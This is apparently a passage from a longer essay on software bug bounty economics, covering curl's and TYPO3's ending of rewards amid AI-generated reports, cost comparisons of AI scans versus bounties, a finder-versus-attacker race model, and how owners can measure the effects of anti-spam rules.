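In July 2026 curl went further and accepted no vulnerability reports. One arrived by e-mail, and Stenberg ignored it. The maintainers caught up on other work, and no emergency followed. Stenberg still expected a rush of delayed reports in August and wrote that nobody could yet know whether attackers had benefited from the pause. On September 15 a researcher at Anthropic reported one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time, and the project released a fix on October 14. If that report had come in early July, it could have gone unread for a month.

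### Buying fixes, second opinions and scans

Google's Patch Rewards Program pays $100 to $15,000 for security improvements to open-source code. According to *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program* (Rudra, 2026), the program pays for a patch only after the project has adopted it and kept it for a month. The project's own maintainers therefore check the patches, and the month gives them time to notice a fix that passed its tests but broke something else.

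Paying for fixes is more useful to owners with a backlog of repairs than to owners with a backlog of reports to check. HackerOne's customers confirm flaws faster than they repair them, so a tested fix would help them. At curl, Stenberg finds that assessing a report takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. Some of the patches that came with Anthropic's 45 findings were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. Paying for patches could also bring in too many of them. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, explains that curl limited each contributor to two open proposals in October, after a steep rise in AI-assisted changes.

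An owner can also pay someone independent to check reports. If a proven finder would do it for $60 an hour, a 45-minute check would cost $45 instead of the $90 the example program pays for its own engineer's time. The owner could mix in old reports with known verdicts to catch a careless verifier. The main risk is that the verifier learns about unfixed flaws.

Since October 26, curl has accepted that risk for low- and medium-severity flaws. It asks finders to report them publicly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess them, and keeps only the more serious reports private. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly more time and doesn't reduce the work per report, but hopes more people will share that work. Early signs are good. By November 21, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*, curl had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, more than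 in any earlier year, and the public reports had given newcomers more ways to start contributing.

The owner's own AI scans are cheap to run, but their findings are expensive to check. Stenberg's slides quote the security company Contrast Security on a scan of a 1.8-million-line application, which cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, 1,000 of them rated high severity. Reviewing them all, at half an hour each, took $128,000 of labor. Contrast sells a competing approach, but its labor figure is consistent with a rate of about $72 an hour.

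Suppose the example program's owner scans its code four times in a month at that price and checks 1,000 findings, the same as the number of reports it receives.

| | A month of bounties | A month of scans |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning fees | $0 | $1,260 |
| Checking 1,000 reports or findings | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Bounties for 50 valid flaws | $100,000 | $0 |
| Total | $190,000 | $91,260 |
| Cost per valid flaw | $3,800 | $1,825 |

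The scans cost half as much per flaw if 5 percent of their findings are valid, and lose their advantage if fewer than 2.4 percent are. The comparison favors scanning most in the first month, because later scans of the same code will mostly repeat what the first one found, while a bounty program can attract someone who searches in a new way.

Results at curl vary widely. Anthropic's scanner reported 45 findings, five of them vulnerabilities, and then another 25 in December, all marked low. But the same scanner found the serious flaw that curl fixed in October. In June, a Trail of Bits engineer working with OpenAI spent a week on curl's code and reported 22 issues, one of which curl was treating as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

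Companies can make good use of both scanning and bounties by scanning first and paying bounties for whatever the scan misses. OpenAI's engineers search its software with the company's own models, in a project called Defense Factory, while the bounty program pays outsiders. Keverenge reports that Google's PageBreak agent has found more than 500 flaws in the company's web applications that let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser.

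Finders will need assurance that an owner who rejects a report as "already known" is telling the truth. The owner could publish a hash of each finding on the day it confirms the flaw, then reveal the finding if a dispute arises. Only confirmed findings should count as already known. Otherwise an owner could run a $315 scan, record 3,560 unchecked guesses and refuse to pay for any real flaw among them.

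### Ending rewards at curl, TYPO3 and Google

Curl's bug bounty ran from April 2019 to January 31, 2026, and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. The Internet Bug Bounty supplied the money, so ending the program saved curl's maintainers time rather than cash. Stenberg blamed the closure on AI-generated junk, worse reports from people, and reporters who tried to poke holes rather than help. He considered charging reporters a fee instead, but thought refunds and international payments would create more work and the fee would keep out some people who had found real flaws.

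| Period | Reward | Reports | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Bounty | No figure | Above 15% |
| 2025 | Bounty | About two a week by July | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | None | Far fewer | No figure |
| April 2026 | None | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| May 2026 | None | More than one a day | No figure |
| Late October 2026 | None | About ten a day at the peak | No figure |
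| Week to November 21, 2026 | None | Eight | None |

Ending rewards may not fully explain the drop in reports in February, because curl also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub that month. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg wondered whether the move explained part of the drop. GitHub's system lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish invalid reports, so curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards. Reports then rose past their old level, and nearly all the fabricated ones disappeared.

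The better quality doesn't seem to come from ending the bounty. When asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. Ending the bounty also didn't keep the volume down for long. In *The pressure* (May 2026), he describes spending almost all his days on security reports and says his wife had voiced concern about his hours.

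In May 2026, TYPO3 stopped paying for flaws in extensions, which add features to its software, but kept rewards for the core product and its infrastructure. By September 9, the year's budget was gone and the security team was spending too much time on reports, many of them minor and some of them duplicates. TYPO3 then ended the rest of the program and said it would have no budget for one in the coming years. Nextcloud had already paused its bounty in April.

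Google also narrowed its open-source program in steps. In March it began requiring stronger proof for memory errors in its two most important groups of projects. Finders had to reproduce the error with an existing automated test or point to a fix that the maintainers had adopted. In April it stopped offering rewards or credit for product flaws in its less important projects, and on October 1 it stopped accepting product reports altogether. Markovic reports that Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

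Google still pays $500 to $31,337 for reports of supply-chain flaws, which are flaws in how it builds and distributes the software, such as an exposed password that would let an attacker publish a fake version. The program used to reward these alongside product flaws, for which payment is now paused. Unlike curl and TYPO3, it doesn't accept unpaid product reports, and instead sends finders to other Google programs or to Patch Rewards.

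### Whether money attracts junk or experts

When curl announced the end of its bounty, it said that rewards give people "too strong incentives" to make up problems, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. TYPO3 also removed its rewards, expecting this to reduce the number of reports.

HackerOne gave curl a comparison showing that curl's reports rose sharply in the year before the closure, while those to other open-source programs that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly. If money alone attracted junk, reports to those programs should have risen too. Stenberg suspects that money was a large part of the explanation but doesn't know why curl suffered more than the others.

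Ending rewards risks driving experts away. Stenberg acknowledged in *Death by a thousand slops* that dropping the money would make curl less attractive to some highly skilled finders. So far, people have kept finding real flaws in curl, which published 24 vulnerabilities with its October release, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*. But curl gets help that a maker of accounting software can't expect. It runs on billions of devices, so finding a flaw in it brings prestige, and companies such as Anthropic search it for free.

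For an ordinary owner, whether to end cash rewards depends mainly on how many careful finders would stay. If the example program stopped paying, each valid report would be worth $6,500 to the owner instead of $4,500. If all the weak reports stopped and all the careful finders stayed, the owner would gain $242,000 a month. The current program gains the owner $135,000 a month, so ending rewards would leave the owner better off if at least 56 percent of the careful finders kept reporting. Compared with the program with a $39 deposit, which gains $162,000, at least 67 percent would have to keep reporting.

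Weak reports might keep coming from people who want credit or practice, but this would raise the break-even shares only slightly, to 59 and 70 percent. Without bounties, the 800 weak reports cost the owner only $7,000 a month more than they are worth.

It matters which finders leave, because the specialists who find the most serious flaws also seem to care most about price. Losing one person who would have reported a $200,000 flaw every three months would cost the program about $67,000 a month. An owner who can't afford a full payout table could therefore thank people for minor flaws instead of paying them, and keep paying for critical flaws that come with proof. To avoid running out of money before the year ends, as TYPO3 did in September, the owner could also divide the yearly budget into monthly amounts and tell finders when a month's money is gone.

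## Testing whether new rules made the software safer

Deposits, caps and proof requirements make it harder or more expensive to report flaws, but not to exploit them. Such rules usually shorten the queue of reports, but this can be because people have stopped reporting real flaws.

Curl's report queue was empty in July 2026 because the project had closed its reporting form. Stenberg (2026) announced the closure in *curl summer of bliss* and conceded that attackers probably wouldn't rest. Few reports arrived for a while after the form reopened, and the team confirmed no new vulnerabilities in the week covered by Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 23, 2026*. By early September the queue was long, and most of it came from the security company AISLE, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*.

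A month later curl had 24 confirmed flaws awaiting release, a record for one release cycle, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 9, 2026*. The fixes also had to go into older versions of curl, so at least some of these flaws already existed during the quiet weeks.

### The race to find a severe flaw

*Merchants of Vulnerabilities* models the search for a severe flaw as a race. The owner chooses a release date and a bounty, and then expert finders and attackers decide how hard to search. If an expert finds the flaw first, the owner pays the bounty and fixes the flaw. If an attacker finds it first, the owner suffers a breach. The model assumes that the attack alerts the owner, who then fixes the flaw, so the race ends either way. Less skilled finders look only for minor flaws, which attackers ignore.

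A searcher's chance of winning depends on their effort compared with their rivals'. With *n* experts and *m* attackers, the chance that a particular expert finds the flaw first is:

*P* = [1 / (*n* + *m*)] × (the expert's effort / the average effort of the expert's rivals)

If 20 experts and 10 attackers all search equally hard, each wins one race in 30. If everyone else then doubles their effort, an expert who keeps searching at the old rate wins about one in 60.

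A higher bounty helps experts win more races, and Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang conclude that whenever a bounty is worth offering, the program raises the owner's profit. In the journal version of their model, the best bounty for a severe flaw rises by 50 cents for each extra dollar a breach would cost and falls by 50 cents for each dollar's worth of reputation the finder gains from the report.

Adding experts doesn't always help, because each newcomer lowers the others' chances and they respond by searching less. For a private program facing ten attackers, the formula gives about five invited experts. But in that calculation the owner sets the bounty to suit the group, whereas an anti-spam rule can shrink the group while the bounty stays the same.

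### Adding the cost of checking

Oyama and colleagues add two things to an earlier version of this model: a cost of checking reports and the option for experts to leave. The checking cost grows with the experts' total search effort, and the paper calls the cost per unit of effort the triage burden. An expert takes part only if the expected profit from searching covers the participation cost, so when a rule raises that cost, experts leave until the remaining ones can expect to cover it.

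The model's base case has ten attackers, a breach that costs the owner 30 units of money, and a bounty of about 20. If a new rule raises the participation cost by about a third and the owner does not change the bounty, the number of experts falls from 25.8 to 8.8 (the model allows fractions of a person). The rest of the table comes from working through the model's equations.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
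|---|---|---|
| Number of experts | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Search effort of each expert | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Chance that a particular expert wins a race | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Chance that an attacker wins it | 58% | 81% |
| Expected breach damage | 8.65 | 12.21 |
| Expected bounties | 4.45 | 2.07 |
| Total cost if checking is free | 13.10 | 14.28 |
| Checking cost at a burden of 0.4 | 3.70 | 1.47 |
| Total cost at a burden of 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 |

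When checking reports is free, the rule adds 3.56 to breach damage and saves 2.39 in bounties, leaving the owner 1.18 worse off (figures are rounded). Each 0.1 of triage burden adds a saving of about 0.56, so the rule lowers the owner's total cost only when the burden exceeds 0.211.

The threshold rises with the damage a breach would do. It is 0.118 when the damage is 10, 0.211 when it is 30 and 0.849 when it is 100, although at 100 the rule drives away every expert. A payment company should therefore be slower to adopt such a rule than the maker of a note-taking app that receives the same reports.

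Even when the rule saves the owner money, it raises the share of races that attackers win from 58 to 81 percent. In this model, the rule never makes the software safer. At best, it saves the owner more than the extra breaches cost them, and that cost may leave out much of what customers lose. The software could still end up safer if the owner spent the savings on finding or fixing flaws.

Oyama and colleagues also consider an owner who keeps adjusting the bounty to the most profitable level. In the base case, this owner never gains from the rule, because they can already respond to too many reports by lowering the bounty, which drives away experts and saves money.

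At a burden of 0.2, this owner responds to the rule by raising the bounty from 17.3 to 19.7. All the experts would have left at the old bounty, and the higher one keeps 42 percent of them, but the owner's total cost still rises from 14.56 to 14.99. At burdens above about 0.3, the owner's best bounty attracts nobody with or without the rule.

This result depends on the owner being able to control the number of reports through the bounty. But reports to curl rose past their old level after it stopped paying. Owners in that position can't reduce the number of reports by cutting the bounty, and a rule may be the only way to do it.

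### Why each finder does better while the program finds less

In the base case, each expert who remains after the rule wins 36 percent more races. These experts have fewer rivals, and they search harder because each has a better chance of being paid. But together the experts win only about 20 percent of the races, down from about 44 percent.

Suppose 26 finders reported 13 severe flaws last year, or one for every two finders. This year nine finders reported six, or two for every three. A platform that tracks average success or earnings per finder would see an improvement, even though the software's owner learned of fewer than half as many severe flaws. Owners should ask platforms for the total numbers of finders and severe flaws.

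### What the model leaves out

The model contains no junk reports. Every report comes from an expert who is seriously searching, and every report costs the same to check. Owners adopt these rules mainly to stop people who aren't searching seriously, so the model includes the harm of the rules but not their main benefit.

That benefit can include finding more flaws. With three engineers, the example program can check 640 of its 1,000 monthly reports, which uncovers 32 of the 50 valid ones. Suppose a rule stops 500 worthless reports and ten valid ones. The engineers can then check all 490 that remain and find 40 valid reports, eight more than before, even though fewer valid reports were submitted.

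The numbers in the model are invented too. Oyama and colleagues chose values comparable with the examples in the original model instead of estimating them from data, and nobody can convert a burden of 0.211 into dollars per report. The threshold stayed above zero in all 13 other sets of values they tried, but it ranged from 0.118 to 1.92.

One doubtful value is the attacker's gain from a severe flaw, which the base case sets at about three times what an expert gets in money and reputation, so attackers win most races. When Oyama and colleagues lowered it until attackers won between 5 and 50 percent of races, the triage burden above which an owner gains from the rule fell to between 0.03 and 0.20. An owner with a triage burden of 0.2 would therefore gain or break even in all of these cases, but would lose slightly in the base case.

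The model also assumes that attackers and finders look for the same flaws. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* tests this assumption for the browsers Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. It compares the flaws that outside finders reported with flaws that attackers had used, 37 in Chromium and 18 in Firefox.

| | Flaws that attackers used | Flaws that outside finders reported |
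|---|---|---|
| Chromium flaws in the stable release | 100% | 78.9% |
| Chromium flaws of high severity | 71.4% | 45.3% |
| Firefox flaws in the stable release | 88.9% | 57.5% |
| Firefox flaws of critical severity | 62.5% | 25.8% |

Attackers concentrated on severe flaws in the versions people use. The type of flaw they exploited most in both browsers, a memory error, was also the most common type in outside reports on Firefox and the second most common for Chromium. But XPConnect, the part of Firefox they exploited most, appeared in relatively few reports. The researchers warn that 55 exploited flaws are too few to generalize from.

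Some of the difference may exist because bounties work. A finder who reports a flaw in a development version keeps it from reaching users, so it never appears among the flaws that attackers exploited. Still, if finders and attackers search for partly different flaws, losing a finder's reports helps attackers less than the model predicts.

### The savings test

Oyama and colleagues also offer a test that needs none of these invented numbers. Attackers can't gain more flaws from a rule than finders stop reporting. So the rule certainly helped the owner if:

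savings > cost of one exploited flaw × drop in valid severe reports

The owner can calculate the savings in checking costs and bounties from its records. Suppose a new rule saves the example program $60,000 a month, and valid severe reports fall from eight to six. If an exploited flaw costs less than $30,000, the rule helped even if attackers exploit both of the flaws that went unreported. To judge whether the public also gained, the owner should include customers' losses in that cost.

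If an exploited flaw costs $200,000, losing the two reports could cost up to $400,000, and the test is inconclusive. The rule may still have helped, because attackers won't find every flaw that goes unreported. With these numbers, the owner saves money overall if attackers exploit fewer than 15 percent of the flaws in the lost reports.

Published rediscovery rates fall on both sides of 15 percent. The Belfer Center's estimate of 15 to 20 percent within a year would mean an expected loss of $60,000 to $80,000, while RAND's rate of under 1 percent per 90 days would mean less than $16,000. Both rates include rediscovery by people who would report the flaw. In the model, somebody always finds a remaining severe flaw and nearly every lost report becomes a breach, which is more pessimistic than either published rate.

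The savings test can also be misleading if reports drop because there are fewer duplicates. The owner should count distinct severe flaws, so that five reports of one flaw count once.

### How long it takes to see an effect

Oyama and colleagues calculated how much data an owner would need to detect the effects in their base case, comparing equal periods before and after the change. Reports fall by 60 percent, and the owner could be fairly confident of detecting this with about 32 reports before the change and 13 after it. Breaches rise by 41 percent, and detecting this takes about 112 breaches before the change and 158 after it. An owner that suffered two such breaches a year would need 56 years of records from before the rule was introduced.

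Their figure covers all reports, most of which are not severe. At curl, more than 90 percent of submissions over the last few years have been below high severity, according to Stenberg (2026), *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. The total number of reports could halve without any change in the number of severe flaws.

Smaller drops also take longer to detect. The example program would need about 28 months of records on each side of the change to detect a fall from eight severe reports a month to six. With only three months on each side, it would expect 24 reports before and 18 after, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. The true loss could plausibly be as high as five or six reports a month. A cautious owner would use that figure in the savings test, which lowers the acceptable cost of an exploited flaw from $30,000 to about $11,000.

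These calculations assume that reports arrive independently, so they give minimums. Most of curl's September queue came from one company, and if that company had submitted nothing that month, the numbers would have dropped without any new rule. Some projects have too few severe flaws for counting them to be useful. Before October 2026, curl had published only two high-severity flaws since 2021 (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

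### What to record before changing a rule

Owners can't reconstruct most of these figures afterwards, so they should start recording them a few months before a change. Pesoli and colleagues similarly recommend that AI search campaigns publish how many reports they sent, how many the recipient accepted and how much review each accepted finding required.

| What to record | What the owner can learn |
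|---|---|
| Reports from newcomers and from proven finders, counted separately | Who has stopped reporting |
| Distinct valid flaws, by severity and by whether users have the affected version | Whether the program still finds what attackers would want |
| Staff time on every report, including rejected ones, and bounties paid | The savings |
| Days from the report to the fix | Whether less junk means faster repairs |
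| Severe flaws the owner learned of some other way | What finders missed |
| The share of submitted proofs that fail | Whether a proof requirement brings real evidence |

The last row matters because AI can produce proofs as well as reports. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. Maintainers rejected 24 percent of the AI-generated proofs, compared with 5 percent of other proofs. A program that counted only how many reports included a proof would miss this difference.

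The owner also has to keep the same standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Earlier in 2026, about 43 percent of security reports to curl turned out to describe ordinary bugs, compared with 80 percent of the 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner. Stenberg (2026) concludes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the scanner labels bugs as vulnerabilities too often, but adds that curl had also tightened its definition of a low-severity vulnerability. Some of those bugs might have been classed as vulnerabilities a few months earlier.

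An owner can measure a shift in its engineers' standards by having them judge 50 old reports again after the rule change, without seeing the first verdicts. If they accepted 20 the first time and only 15 the second, stricter judging accounts for part of any fall in valid reports.

The owner can scan the software to learn which flaws finders miss. Suppose a scan finds 50 real flaws, 30 of which finders had already reported. A year after the rule change, a scan of new code finds another 50, of which finders had reported 20. The finders' share has fallen from 60 to 40 percent, and a drop that large would happen by chance only about one time in 20. The owner should use the same scanner both times, because a better one would find harder flaws and make the finders look worse.

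The two scans can't measure everything, since finders who use similar AI tools will tend to report the same flaws the scanner finds. In the browser study, outside finders and the companies' own teams reported significantly different kinds of flaws. The owner's scans would therefore miss some of what outsiders contribute, and wouldn't show if those contributions stopped.

### Introducing one rule at a time

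In a simple before-and-after comparison, a new rule would appear to cause improvements that would have happened anyway. Liu and colleagues found that the share of AI-involved reports that maintainers judged valid rose by about 4.9 percentage points a quarter between 2024 and September 2026. They studied all kinds of bug reports, not just security reports, so the trend in a bounty program could differ. If a program did have the same trend, a rule with no effect would seem to have raised the share of valid reports by about ten percentage points within six months.

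An owner with several products can avoid this by staggering the change. Suppose it has ten products and starts requiring a deposit for reports on five of them, chosen at random, then adds the other five after six months. During those six months, the share of reports that are valid rises from 10 to 25 percent on the products with a deposit and from 10 to 20 percent on the rest. The deposit probably accounts for five of the 15 percentage points.

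Finders may move to the products without a deposit, which would make the deposit seem to drive away more people than it does. The owner should also check whether the number of severe flaws across all ten products has changed.

An owner with only one product could apply the deposit rule to a random half of new accounts and compare how many valid severe flaws each half reports. It would need to verify identities first, so that nobody can keep opening accounts until they get one without a deposit. Switching the rule on and off every few months would be less reliable, because finders could save their reports for the months when it is off.

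It also helps to change nothing else during the test. In the autumn of 2026 curl moved minor reports into public view, raised its bar for low-severity flaws and joined Anthropic's scanning program at about the same time. By mid-November it had 18 confirmed flaws awaiting the next release, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*. Nobody could tell from that number what any one change had done. The maintainers were overloaded and had good reason not to wait, but a company with paid staff can usually leave a few months between changes.

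The owner should decide in advance which result would make it reconsider the rule. For the example program, which used to receive 24 severe reports every three months, this could be 18 or fewer in the same period. Chance alone would cause that about one time in eight, so the result shouldn't end the rule automatically, but it is a reason to ask the proven finders who have stopped reporting why they stopped.
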